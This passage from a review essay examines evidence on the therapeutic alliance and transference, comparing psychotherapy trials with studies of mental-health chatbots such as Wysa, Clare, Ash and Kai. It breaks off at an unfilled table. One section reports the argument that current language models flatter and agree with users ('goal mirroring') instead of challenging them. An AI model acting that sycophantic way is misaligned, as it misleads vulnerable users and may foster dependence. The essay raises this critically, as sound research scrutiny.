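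Differences between therapists provide some further evidence. Flückiger and colleagues cite earlier work in which therapists accounted for a considerable share of the link between alliance and outcome, meaning that some therapists form better alliances across their caseloads and also get better results. Clients' personalities cannot easily explain this, unless the easier clients keep ending up with the same therapists. But these therapists might also be better at other things that researchers did not measure.

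In a trial reported in *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025), 100 people with depression rated the alliance twice before meeting their therapist and then every week. The change between the first two ratings predicted both how the alliance developed and how much their symptoms improved, even after the researchers controlled for the patients' expectations of treatment and previous experience of it. The patients had not yet worked with the therapist, so the early scores must have reflected something in the patients themselves, perhaps growing hope or willingness to take part. A rising alliance score therefore does not prove that the therapist is doing anything, and a user could likewise give a chatbot a high score before it had helped them.

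Breakdowns in the alliance, called ruptures, might show what happens when the alliance gets worse. But in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found only four publications that measured ruptures directly and met their other criteria.

### Can therapy with a poor alliance do harm?

Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) make the boldest causal claim in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*. They reanalysed a British trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis, an illness in which people may hear voices or hold delusions. The trial randomly assigned people to routine care alone or to routine care plus either cognitive behavioural therapy or supportive counselling. After 18 months, psychiatrists who did not know which treatment each person had received scored their symptoms on the Positive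 and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which runs from 30 to 210. People offered either therapy scored about 6 points lower than people in routine care alone, and the two therapies did equally well.

Goldsmith and colleagues wanted to know the effect of each extra session at different levels of alliance. Comparing treated patients directly would have run into the same problem as with the HIV vaccine, so they used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects which treatment people get, or how much of it, and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Random assignment is the classic example. But random assignment alone can't separate the effect of attending sessions from the effect of a good alliance, so the researchers combined it with facts recorded before treatment, such as symptom severity, years of education and how long the psychosis had gone untreated.

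Among people offered therapy, those facts predict who will attend and who will form a good alliance. Because assignment was random, the routine-care group contains the same kinds of people, who would have attended and formed alliances in much the same way if offered therapy. Researchers can then compare outcomes with and without therapy for people likely to form a good alliance, and do the same for people likely to form a poor one. If therapy has a larger benefit for people likely to form a good alliance, researchers using this method attribute the difference to the alliance.

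Patients had rated the alliance at the fourth session on a scale from 0 to 7. At a score of 7, each session attended lowered the later PANSS score by 2.91 points (confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). At a score of 0, each session raised it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). The model is a straight line, so the effect of one session at alliance A is

7.74 − 1.52 × A,

where 1.52 is the distance between the two estimates, 10.65 points, divided by the 7 points of the scale. The effect is zero when A is 7.74 / 1.52, or about 5.1. At an alliance of 6, each session would lower symptoms by about 1.4 points, and at 4 it would raise them by about 1.7. A patient who gave the alliance a middling score would, on this model, have been better off staying at home.

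There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, 45% of the alliance scores in the treated group were missing. The researchers used a method that fills such gaps correctly if the other recorded data explain which scores are missing. That may not be so here, because a patient who dislikes the therapist may stop coming or decline to fill in the form. Goldsmith and colleagues report similar findings when they left out patients with missing scores. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show what those patients thought.

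The estimate for the worst alliance is also an extrapolation, because patients seldom give ratings near the bottom of these scales. In a trial for generalised anxiety, *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, average WAI scores were about 5.9 out of 7, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Patients with psychosis may well give lower ratings on a different scale, but a straight line fitted mostly to middling and high scores predicts outcomes at zero poorly. The result at zero is hard to believe, because the psychosis trial offered six weekly sessions and two boosters, and eight sessions at 7.74 points each would add 62 points to a patient's score, ten times the average benefit of therapy in that trial. Dunn and colleagues add that zero on such a scale is arbitrary and does not mean that there is no alliance.

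Ginestet, Emsley and Landau (2017), in *Dose–response modeling in mental health using stein‐like estimators with instrumental variables*, reanalysed data from 207 people in the trial. They checked for weak instruments, which barely predict the variable they stand in for and so make this kind of estimate unreliable. By a common rule of thumb, the F statistic should be above 10. They obtained 227 for the number of sessions and 33 for sessions multiplied by alliance. Both are high, but assignment guarantees much of that strength because nobody in routine care had any sessions. Neither figure shows how well the instruments distinguish a good alliance from good attendance.

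Ginestet and colleagues also compared three ways of estimating the effects. Their coefficients for patients with complete outcome data imply these effects of one session on the PANSS score.

| Analysis | At alliance 7 | At alliance 0 | Alliance at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith and colleagues, instrumental variables | −2.9 | +7.7 | 5.1 |
| Ginestet and colleagues, instrumental variables | −2.4 | +6.6 | 5.1 |
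| Ginestet and colleagues, weighted mixture of methods | −1.7 | +4.1 | 5.0 |
| Ginestet and colleagues, ordinary regression | −1.0 | +1.8 | 4.6 |

All four analyses put the turning point near 5 and find that sessions help more when the alliance is better, but their estimates of how much harm a very poor alliance does vary widely. Oddly, using instrumental variables made the estimated effect of alliance larger. If patients who were likely to improve anyway had been forming better alliances, removing that bias should have made the effect smaller. Random error in the alliance scores might explain the increase, because it shrinks the ordinary estimate. A flaw in the instruments might also explain it, because the method assumes that education, for example, changes the benefit of therapy only through attendance and alliance. If educated patients also found the written exercises easier, the analysis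 would wrongly attribute the resulting benefit to the alliance.

These figures all come from one trial, so their agreement is not replication. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a separate trial in psychosis in which continuing therapy seemed to harm patients who engaged poorly and did not receive the full treatment, but that analysis examined how much therapy patients received, not how they rated the alliance. The trial that produced the figures also did not assign therapists at random. Its results show which kinds of patient gain or lose from more sessions, but not whether a therapist who improved a poor alliance would turn harm into benefit. They do justify checking the alliance early with people who have psychosis, and reconsidering whether to continue when the alliance is poor. They don't provide a cut-off for other patients, let alone for users of software.

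### What might the alliance do?

An experiment that changed only the alliance would answer the causal question more directly. Researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship, but they can vary how therapists behave. The Association for Psychological Science's *Patients Believe in Psychotherapy More When Practitioners Demonstrate Warmth and Competence* describes an online experiment in which people watched videos of a therapist whose warmth and competence varied. They felt most comfortable with the alliance and expected the most from treatment when the therapist was both warm and competent, but none of them received treatment. Kaiser reports that when counsellors used a neutral or a warm style with real people, both styles received equally high alliance ratings, so researchers could not study the effects of a difference in alliance. He concludes that researchers still lack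 a proven way to change the alliance at will.

Studies of the steps between alliance and recovery give some support to the other half of Bordin's theory, that the alliance helps by making the work of treatment possible. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often receive exposure therapy, in which they face what they fear, such as a dirty door handle, without carrying out their usual ritual. The review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes three studies in which patients' adherence to these exercises fully accounted for the effect of alliance on symptoms. Patients with a better alliance did more of the exercises, which reduced their symptoms. In the recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most often, the alliance had no detectable influence on the fall in symptoms. For this disorder, at least, a good alliance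 seems to help mainly by getting patients to do the exercises.

A treatment may even work without a lasting relationship with one therapist. Kaiser mentions the Dutch PSYTREC clinics, which treat thousands of people a year for post-traumatic stress disorder and give them a different therapist at every session, apparently with good results. Patients may still agree with the clinic about goals and tasks, but they have little chance to form a personal bond with any one therapist.

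In *Alliance in internet-based interventions*, all three WAI scales correlated positively with outcome: .25 for agreement on tasks, .19 for agreement on goals, and only .12 for the bond. The task correlation corresponds to about 6% of the variance in outcome, and the bond correlation to between 1% and 2%. These correlations don't establish that the alliance causes improvement, because clients may agree with a task after noticing that it is working. But they give little reason to expect that someone who feels close to an online treatment will improve much more than someone who doesn't.

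## What do alliance scores for chatbots measure and predict?

Users of therapy chatbots often report a good working alliance within days, with average scores close to those that clients give human therapists. In some studies, users who gave higher scores also improved more. Researchers disagree about whether these scores measure an alliance, and no study described below shows that a better alliance with a chatbot causes users to recover.

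### Replacing "therapist" with a chatbot's name

Researchers usually adapt the WAI-SR for chatbots by changing one word. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) studied Clare, a chatbot that people can text or talk to by phone. They replaced "therapist" with "Clare", so the item "My therapist and I respect each other" becomes "Clare and I respect each other".

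To answer, a user has to decide what it would mean for software to respect her. Three users who had the same conversations could interpret the item differently. One may take respect to mean polite replies and choose 5, another may think that no program respects anybody and choose 1, and a third may rate how much she likes the app. The goal and task items are easier to apply to chatbots. Someone who wants to sleep better can tell whether the chatbot keeps to that aim and whether its exercises seem useful, without having an opinion on whether it has feelings.

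Schäfer and colleagues also write that the scores may reflect users' expectations, satisfaction, or tendency to see human qualities in software, and that it is uncertain whether the questionnaires capture equivalent processes with AI. Without evidence that a questionnaire measures the same thing in both settings (measurement invariance), a chatbot's average score cannot safely be compared with a therapist's. The cut-off of 3.45 out of 5 for a "high" alliance comes from human therapy, so it cannot safely be applied to chatbots without that evidence either.

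Some questionnaires differ more from the original. The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure has 25 items, and its developers dropped some items from the scale for human therapists and wrote new ones for apps. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has only six items, two each for goal, task and bond. Xu writes in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* that lower scores on this inventory indicate a stronger alliance, but the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* treats higher scores as a sign of a stronger alliance.

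### How high the scores are

Woebot and Wysa are earlier therapy chatbots that allow less open conversation than current ones. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave the WAI-SR to 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression who had installed the app within the previous five days. The average score was 3.64 out of 5, and 3.98 for the bond items. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again. Two members of the research team worked for Wysa's maker.

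Xu asked 26 adults to use both Woebot and Wysa for four weeks, keep a diary and give interviews. Eighteen, including people with high and low well-being, described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the two. Whether a bond formed depended partly on how well the chatbot suited the person. Some wanted to lead the conversation and others wanted the chatbot to lead, and some cared more about useful advice than about warmth, differences that a single average does not show.

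A randomised trial with 210 people tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more in people given Therabot than in people on a waiting list. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, cite it among trials in which users' alliance scores were comparable to scores for human therapists. People on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate, so the trial did not test whether a good alliance with Therabot contributed to the improvement.

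Clare's users gave an average alliance score of 3.76 after three to five days, in a study that began with 527 people. In the follow-up, published in November 2026, 53 of 348 active users met the criteria for the sample at four weeks and 21 did at eight weeks. To be included, people had to keep using Clare and complete the questionnaires, so some of those missing may have kept using it.

In the first days, the 53 people in the four-week sample had rated their alliance with Clare 3.20 on average, and the 21 in the eight-week sample had rated it 2.91, both well below 3.76. If 3.76 is the average for all 348 active users, the 295 who were not in the four-week sample had averaged about 3.86. Users who left had apparently rated the alliance higher at the start than users who stayed, although one might expect a good alliance to keep people in the study.

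Ash, made by Slingshot AI, has the highest alliance scores. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety and found an average alliance score of 3.96 in the sixth week. Slingshot AI researchers worked on both Ash studies. Bond was the highest of the three parts of the score for Ash, and for Clare at every assessment.

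| Chatbot and sample | Goal | Task | Bond | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 53 users, first days | 3.15 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Clare, same 53 users, four weeks | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Clare, 21 users, eight weeks | 3.21 | 3.20 | 3.61 | 3.34 |
| Ash, week six | 3.97 | 3.81 | 4.09 | 3.96 |

The bond items, on which chatbots seem to score highest, are also the hardest to interpret when the partner is software. In internet-based treatment, the bond predicted outcome less well (.12) than agreement on tasks (.25) or goals (.19), so a high bond score seems to give less reason to expect improvement than a high score on either of the others.

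Van Swearingen and colleagues examined a larger group of 1,284 Ash users with one item, "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals". The average rose from 3.38 after the first session to 3.64 in week four, a small change (d = 0.20). These users spent a median of 2,341 minutes (about 39 hours) with Ash in four weeks, whereas Clare's 53 remaining users averaged 24 messages and three short calls over a similar period. Yet Clare's goal score at four weeks was 3.32, only about a third of a point lower than Ash's. The items and the people differed, but the results suggest that users can give scores in the middle threes to very different relationships.

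Scores also vary little with the kind of therapy a chatbot offers. *Anna vs. Judith* randomly assigned people with social anxiety to an AI therapist that used either psychodynamic or cognitive behavioural therapy. On a short weekly alliance questionnaire, the psychodynamic and cognitive behavioural groups averaged 22.3 and 21.7 after one week, and 25.1 and 24.2 after four weeks. Bordin would have expected an alliance in both treatments, but the results could look the same if users were only rating how pleasant they found the chatbot.

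### The trial with Israeli students

The largest trial to measure alliance with a chatbot took place in Israel in 2025. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). Kai works through ordinary messaging apps and combines conversation with exercises from cognitive behavioural and related therapies. Licensed clinicians review messages that the system flags as signs of acute distress. According to Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, the researchers encouraged students to use Kai at least three times a week, and psychologists led the therapy groups for 90 minutes every week.

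Anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, fell about 2.2 points more in the Kai group than in either other group. Depression fell 2.0 points more in the Kai group than in the waiting-list group. Well-being improved more in the Kai group than in both other groups, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the trial, gives group averages that make the anxiety result less impressive. It covers 977 students and includes an analysis of whether attachment style changed the results.

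| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The trial took place during a period of national stress, and preventing a rise in anxiety is a benefit. But group therapy did no better on anxiety than waiting, so the trial does not show that Kai matches a therapy that works. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, said in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that she would not describe the result as AI being better than therapy.

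Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group was missing at the three-month follow-up. Still, random assignment gives good reason to think being offered Kai helped students over the 12 weeks, at least by their own account.

### Why the link with improvement is not evidence of cause

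Students who reported a stronger alliance with Kai used it more (beta = .31) and improved more (beta = −.58; the minus sign means fewer symptoms). The second coefficient is large, but because it is a beta, it cannot be compared directly with the correlation of .278 in human therapy.

The researchers randomised which students received Kai, but not how strong an alliance those students formed with it. Suppose 100 of the 336 students in the Kai group would have felt better after 12 weeks anyway because their exams had ended, and they rated their alliance with Kai 4.5 out of gratitude. The other 236 felt no better and rated it 3.5. Alliance would then strongly predict improvement within the Kai group even if it had no effect on anyone. The waiting list shows how students fare on average without Kai, but not which Kai users would have recovered without help.

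As in human therapy, students' readiness to work on a problem, or a good mood on the day they filled in the questionnaires, could account for some of the link between alliance and improvement. In Shoshani's account, alliance predicted engagement and engagement predicted improvement. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) also describes alliance's link with improvement as indirect.

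Based on the published figures, engagement can explain only part of the −.58. An indirect effect is the product of its steps, and the step from alliance to engagement is .31. Even if engagement predicted improvement perfectly, with a beta of −1, the route through engagement would account for at most −.31. The rest must come from something else, perhaps comfort that students drew from the relationship itself or one of the biases just described.

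### What other studies found about prediction

Hull and colleagues measured users' alliance with Ash in the second week. Higher scores went with more improvement by the sixth week, and their models accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety, close to the 8% in human therapy. Improvement after the second week can't have raised the alliance scores, but users who had already begun to feel better by then could have rated Ash more highly. The study also had no control group.

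The researchers classified 57% of participants as non-responders, although the average alliance score across all participants was close to 4 out of 5. A good average alliance score for a chatbot therefore doesn't mean that most of its users are getting better.

The correlations were weaker among Clare's users. At four weeks, those between alliance and depression, anxiety, loneliness or social anxiety were all .20 or smaller in magnitude. With 53 people, chance can move a correlation by about .27 in either direction, so the results are consistent with no link and also with one as strong as in human therapy. Social anxiety and general stress fell somewhat in this group and loneliness rose slightly, but without a control group there is no way to tell whether Clare caused these changes.

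In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, users who said early on that they felt understood, or that the chatbot seemed professional, improved more. The amount of use did not predict improvement. But the researchers paid people to use the chatbot, and some admitted using it mainly to qualify for payment, so the amount of use was a poor guide to interest.

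If alliance works by keeping people engaged, users with higher scores should use a chatbot more. They did in the student trial, and heavier Ash users also had higher scores at week four, though each measure of use accounted for only about 2% of the variance. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, the correlation between alliance and frequency of use was .26. But among Clare's users, those who sent more messages gave lower scores (correlations between −.28 and −.36), perhaps because people who were not getting what they wanted kept trying to explain themselves. Given these mixed results, companies cannot treat hours of use as a measure of alliance.

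In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues pooled 11 randomised trials, with 2,220 participants in total, to examine whether the way a chatbot converses matters. On average, depression fell by 0.46 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 more to 0.10 less, so the result was not statistically significant. Reviewers then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on six features, including emotional responsiveness, depth of dialogue and how much control users had.

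More people completed the programme in trials of chatbots rated high on emotional responsiveness, structured feedback or frequency of interaction. The links between these features and depression were inconsistent. A responsive chatbot may keep people in treatment without making the treatment work better. Alliance was not among the rated features, and the ratings described the chatbots rather than what users felt, so the analysis provides no direct evidence about whether alliance helps.

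### Is it an alliance?

Malouin-Lachance and colleagues argue that a digital therapeutic alliance exists. In their review, 16 of the 28 studies dealt with agreement on goals, 8 with agreement on tasks and 12 with the bond. Some chatbots set goals with the user at the start. In one study of smartphone apps without a therapist, the six-item digital questionnaire predicted how much people used the app and how far their distress fell, so its score is worth collecting even if people disagree about what to call it.

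Their definition of alliance is broader than Bordin's because it also includes user engagement and whatever helps or hinders it. This is a mistake if researchers want to test whether a good alliance makes people engage more, because engagement is already part of the alliance by definition. The conflicting results for Ash and Clare are a reason to measure alliance and engagement separately.

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, would drop the term "alliance" for today's chatbots. Human therapists sometimes question what a client wants or believes, and the alliance may suffer and then recover. Current language models tend to flatter and agree with their users (sycophancy). Cadena and colleagues argue that users do not really agree on goals with these models, because agreement means little when the other party never objects. They call this apparent agreement "goal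 mirroring", and argue that when a user and a chatbot seem to have settled on a task together, the chatbot has merely complied.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to stop feeling guilty about avoiding his friends. A chatbot that simply adopts this goal would get a high goal score. A therapist might ask whether he would rather see his friends again, talk it through with him and help him choose a different goal, and might also get a high score. The scores would not distinguish these two cases, although they may lead to very different results.

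Cadena and colleagues propose replacing the alliance with a "digital therapeutic nexus" that has three levels. At the informational level, a chatbot answers questions, for example by listing the steps of a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it comforts the user and asks follow-up questions but avoids confrontation. Cadena and colleagues see the greatest risk of dependence at this level. At the transformational level, the chatbot draws on the user's history, challenges the user when clinically appropriate, and repairs the relationship afterwards. Cadena and colleagues place all current systems at the first two levels and would use alliance questionnaires only at the third.

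The criticism of goal scores is convincing, but the rule about when to measure alliance is not. The argument implies that alliance scores for supportive chatbots should not predict recovery, and researchers could not test this if they stopped using the questionnaires with those chatbots. The evidence from Ash and Kai suggests that the scores do predict something, whatever the reason. The paper also presents no new data, and its description of chatbots as only comforting users may be too simple. Hull and colleagues used software to classify short stretches of conversation with Ash. The software detected empathic validation in 97% of them and attempts to help users see a situation differently in 45%. Nobody has shown whether those attempts amount to the kind of challenge that Cadena and colleagues mean.

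Researchers can keep the term "digital therapeutic alliance" if they use it only for what users report. The term is misleading when a company cites a WAI-SR score of 3.8 as evidence that its chatbot does what a therapist with the same score does.

### Does a bond without agreed goals mark a risk?

If most of the benefit comes from agreement on goals and tasks, a strong bond without it might keep people using a chatbot that does not help them. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) offers some evidence from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, using 5,126 posts that describe or ask about using AI for emotional support. Many of the posts are about general assistants such as ChatGPT, and others are about companion chatbots. Language models labelled each post for the user's overall feeling about the AI and for the three parts of the alliance.

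The researchers measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). They left out neutral posts and posts that did not mention the part of the alliance in question.

| Part of the alliance | Association with positive or negative feeling (V) | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on tasks | .93 | 2,414 |
| Agreement on goals | .79 | 1,954 |
| Bond | .12 | 855 |

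Users who described a strong bond were thus only slightly more likely to be positive about the AI than those who described a weak one. Posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings often mentioned addiction or emotional dependence. Dependence was also the risk people raised most often in the whole collection, and it appeared most often with companionship.

Part of the contrast between .93 and .12 comes from how the researchers defined their labels. They counted tasks as "aligned" if the AI was helping with things such as coping or reflection. Someone who writes that ChatGPT helps them cope will nearly always be positive about ChatGPT, so the two labels measure nearly the same thing. Feeling understood by a chatbot differs more clearly from being glad to have used it. The model that labelled the alliance also made errors. When checked against human judgement on a scale from 0 to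 1, it scored .78 for bond, .71 for task and .64 for goal.

Aghakhani and Rezapour report that "misaligned" alliances were more common when people used AI for company. They called an alliance misaligned only if goals and tasks did not match and the bond was also weak, so the 83 posts in that category cannot show what happens when a strong bond exists without agreed goals.

People who post about chatbots are not typical of chatbot users. A post records what someone felt while writing it, but does not show whether their symptoms changed or whether the bond came before the dependence. Aghakhani and Rezapour say their results should not count as evidence of benefit or harm.

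*Immerse & befriend*, a study of a mental health app that tells users a story, is consistent with the same suspicion. Users who saw the app's conversational agent as a friend enjoyed the app more and intended to keep using it, but seeing the agent as a friend was not significantly associated with how stressed they felt. But people can want to return to something enjoyable without being dependent on it. Many use companion chatbots for company, and the absence of a treatment goal may not be a problem for them.

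The idea does yield a testable prediction about harm. Among users with equally strong bonds, those who report little agreement on goals and tasks should find it harder to cut down on chatbot use months later, and should neglect other parts of their lives more. If they do no worse than the others, a bond without agreed goals is not a warning sign.

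## What has been shown about transference, in therapy and with chatbots?

An alliance questionnaire records how a user feels about a chatbot now. Calling those feelings transference adds the claim that they came from earlier relationships. Clinicians who say that transference is real may mean that people repeat old relationship patterns with new people, that clients repeat them with their therapists, or that clients get better when a therapist points out the repetition. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a client might treat her therapist as she once treated her father and gain nothing from hearing about it.

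### Repeating old patterns with new people

The psychologist Susan Andersen has tested transference in experiments since about 1990. Participants typically come to the laboratory twice, for what seem to be separate studies. On the first visit, each participant names someone important to her, such as a parent, sibling or friend, and writes short sentences about that person. For example, a student might write that her sister tells terrible jokes, worries about money, sings in the car and never forgets a birthday.

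On the second visit, the experimenter gives the participant a description of a stranger who is supposedly sitting next door. Some of its sentences closely match what she wrote about her sister. Another participant, who wrote about nobody like the stranger, reads the same description. Both groups read the same kinds of description, so a difference between them must come from the resemblance to someone the reader knows.

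The student then takes a memory test. She sees a list of sentences and rates how confident she is that each one was in the description. Some of them fit her sister but were not there, for example that the stranger never forgets a birthday. Participants tend to be more confident of having read such sentences when the stranger resembles their own significant other. The size of this memory effect is

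M = C(own) − C(other),

where C(own) is the average confidence about these unseen sentences when the stranger resembles the participant's own significant other, and C(other) is the average when the stranger resembles somebody else's. If the averages were 2.6 and 2.1 on a four-point scale, M would be 0.5. The student has filled gaps in her picture of the stranger with what she knows about her sister.

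Participants also report liking a stranger more, and expecting a warmer reception, when the stranger resembles someone they love rather than someone they dislike. *Transference in everyday experience* (1998), which reviews these experiments, also describes effects on people's feelings, their motivation and how they evaluate themselves, and treats transference as a normal process.

Andersen and Chen (2002), in *The Relational Self*, attribute the results to how people store memories. Someone who remembers a critical father also remembers what he was like around his father, so a stranger who resembles the father may bring back both the expectation of criticism and the son's habit of apologising. Cues in the situation usually trigger this, but some memories come to mind so readily that they affect many encounters. If the theory is right, a few users might respond to almost any chatbot as they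 once responded to a parent, while most would do so only if the chatbot resembled that parent.

Faces can have a similar effect. In *I like you but I don't know why*, Günaydin, Zayas and colleagues (2012) photographed 30 heterosexual couples and blended each person's face equally with each of 12 strangers' faces. Two to four weeks later, participants saw 24 blended faces for half a second each and answered questions such as whether the person was trustworthy. Half the blends included their own partner's face, and half included the face of another participant's partner. Women judged the blends that included their own partner more favourably (d = 0.87), even when the researchers excluded everyone who had noticed a resemblance. Men showed no clear effect (d = 0.12). The effect was stronger among people who were happier in their relationships, which suggests that feelings about the partner carried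 over. The researchers thought it unlikely that participants were just responding to features they found attractive, but did not test this directly.

These experiments provide the comparison that Grünbaum asked for, because the researchers decided who would meet a stranger with a familiar pattern. But they support a narrower claim than Freud's. Andersen and Miranda (2000) write in *Transference* that Freud "got it partly right", and that they know of no evidence that transference comes from unconscious psychosexual conflict. The significant other in an experiment may be a current boyfriend, so the results do not show that childhood relationships matter more than recent ones. The experiments also mostly measure first impressions, which people may correct as they get to know someone.

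### Repeating them with the therapist

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Lester Luborsky devised the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme (CCRT) method to find repeated patterns in the short stories clients often tell in therapy about their dealings with other people. Judges read therapy transcripts and pick out about ten stories per client. For each story, they identify what the client wanted, how the other person responded, and how the client then reacted. The most frequent wish, response and reaction together form the client's core theme.

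Suppose a man tells ten stories about his wife, his boss and his brother. He wants recognition in seven, the other person ignores him in six, and he goes quiet in five. Together, these three patterns form his core theme. The pervasiveness of his wish, the share of stories in which it appears, is 70%.

Researchers usually report how well judges agree as a kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

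κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is .30 / .50 = .60. In a sample of 35 clients, Luborsky and his colleague Paul Crits-Christoph reported kappas between .61 and .70 for the three parts of the theme, using a version that gives credit for near misses. That is respectable for clinical judgement, and far better than the eight Chicago analysts managed in the 1950s when they tried to agree on free interpretations. The method asks judges to classify what a client said and leaves out what it might mean unconsciously, which probably explains most of the improvement.

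In 1992 Fried, Crits-Christoph and Luborsky used the method to test transference directly. They found that the themes in a client's stories about the therapist were more like the themes in that client's stories about other people than like those in different clients' stories. The result could easily have been the opposite, so it is evidence that clients bring a characteristic pattern into therapy.

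A match between a client's stories about his therapist and about other people doesn't show that the pattern distorts what he sees. The man who goes quiet when he feels ignored may be hard to talk to, so his boss, brother and therapist give him less attention. His stories would then match because people treat him similarly. He is also the only source of the stories, and some people describe every encounter as a disappointment. A match between his stories about his therapist and his boss also isn't evidence about his childhood.

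Luborsky and Crits-Christoph also followed how core themes changed during treatment. Clients' wishes about other people appeared in roughly two-thirds of their stories early in therapy and in nearly as many towards the end, but their negative emotional reactions became clearly less common.

The method needs only a person's stories, so researchers could apply it to what users say about a chatbot, as they do to what clients say about a therapist.

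### Does interpreting transference help?

*Transference and Its Usefulness in Psychotherapy* describes long-standing disputes among therapists over whether to interpret transference early or late, whether to interpret its friendly or its hostile forms, and whether to interpret it only with relatively healthy patients or also with those who have personality disorders. The review also notes that research results have been inconsistent.

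The best evidence comes from Norway. In the First Experimental Study of Transference Interpretations (FEST), researchers randomly assigned 100 adults with depression, anxiety or personality disorders to psychodynamic therapy with transference interpretation (52 people) or without it (48). Everybody could attend up to 40 weekly sessions of 45 minutes. Ulberg, Amlo and Høglend (2014), in *Manual for transference work scale*, describe five things that therapists did in the first group and avoided in the second:

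1. They drew attention to what was happening between patient and therapist. A remark as simple as "So here we are now" counted.
2. They encouraged patients to explore their feelings about the therapy and the therapist.
3. They asked patients what they believed the therapist thought or felt about them.
4. They included themselves when they interpreted a patient's inner conflict.
5. They linked a repeated pattern in the patient's other relationships, sometimes with parents, to what was happening in the session.

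Only the last two are interpretations in the traditional sense, and Ulberg and colleagues regard the others as preparation for them. Raters scored the use of these techniques on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.7 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the two groups received different treatment.

Patients in both groups improved substantially and kept improving or held their gains up to the three-year follow-up. The groups did not differ significantly. But patients with a lifelong pattern of poor relationships and patients with personality disorders gained more from therapy with transference interpretation than from therapy without it, which the researchers had not expected. Women also responded better than men, especially women with difficult relationships. Among patients with difficult relationships, interpretation helped most when the alliance was weak, which suggests that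 talking about the therapeutic relationship may be useful mainly when something in it is going badly.

If some patients gained from interpretation and the average patient did not, the remaining patients may have done worse with it. The overall effect is

E = p × E₁ + (1 − p) × E₂,

where p is the proportion of patients with poor relationships, E₁ is the effect on them, and E₂ is the effect on everyone else. If half the patients gained 4 points and the overall effect were exactly zero, the other half must have lost 4. The trial shows only that the overall effect was too small to detect, so the others may have lost less than that or simply gained nothing. Either way, the result does not support using the technique with everybody.

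The findings about particular kinds of patient are also less certain than a main result. A trial of 100 people has an average of only 12 or 13 patients in each of the eight combinations of treatment, sex and quality of relationships. Researchers who examine several possible moderators in a sample this small will sometimes find one by chance.

The increase in patients' insight during treatment statistically accounted for the long-term benefit of interpretation, which fits the psychoanalytic explanation that people change because they come to understand themselves. However, according to *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy*, only one study that isolated the technique has linked it to insight and then to better relationships.

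### The trial with adolescents

A second Norwegian trial tested transference work with 16- to 18-year-olds who had major depression. Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, randomly assigned 70 of them to 28 weeks of psychoanalytic therapy with or without the technique. One withdrew, leaving 39 in the group with transference work and 30 in the group without. The 12 therapists treated patients in both groups, so better therapists in one group cannot explain the results. Neither the patients nor the independent evaluators knew who was in which group.

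The main outcome was the Psychodynamic Functioning Scales, on which clinicians rate patients' family relations, friendships, tolerance of feelings, insight and problem-solving. Higher scores are better. The researchers also measured depression with the Beck Depression Inventory, which patients fill in, and the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which a clinician fills in. Lower scores are better on both.

| Average score | Before | End of treatment | One year later |
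|---|---|---|---|
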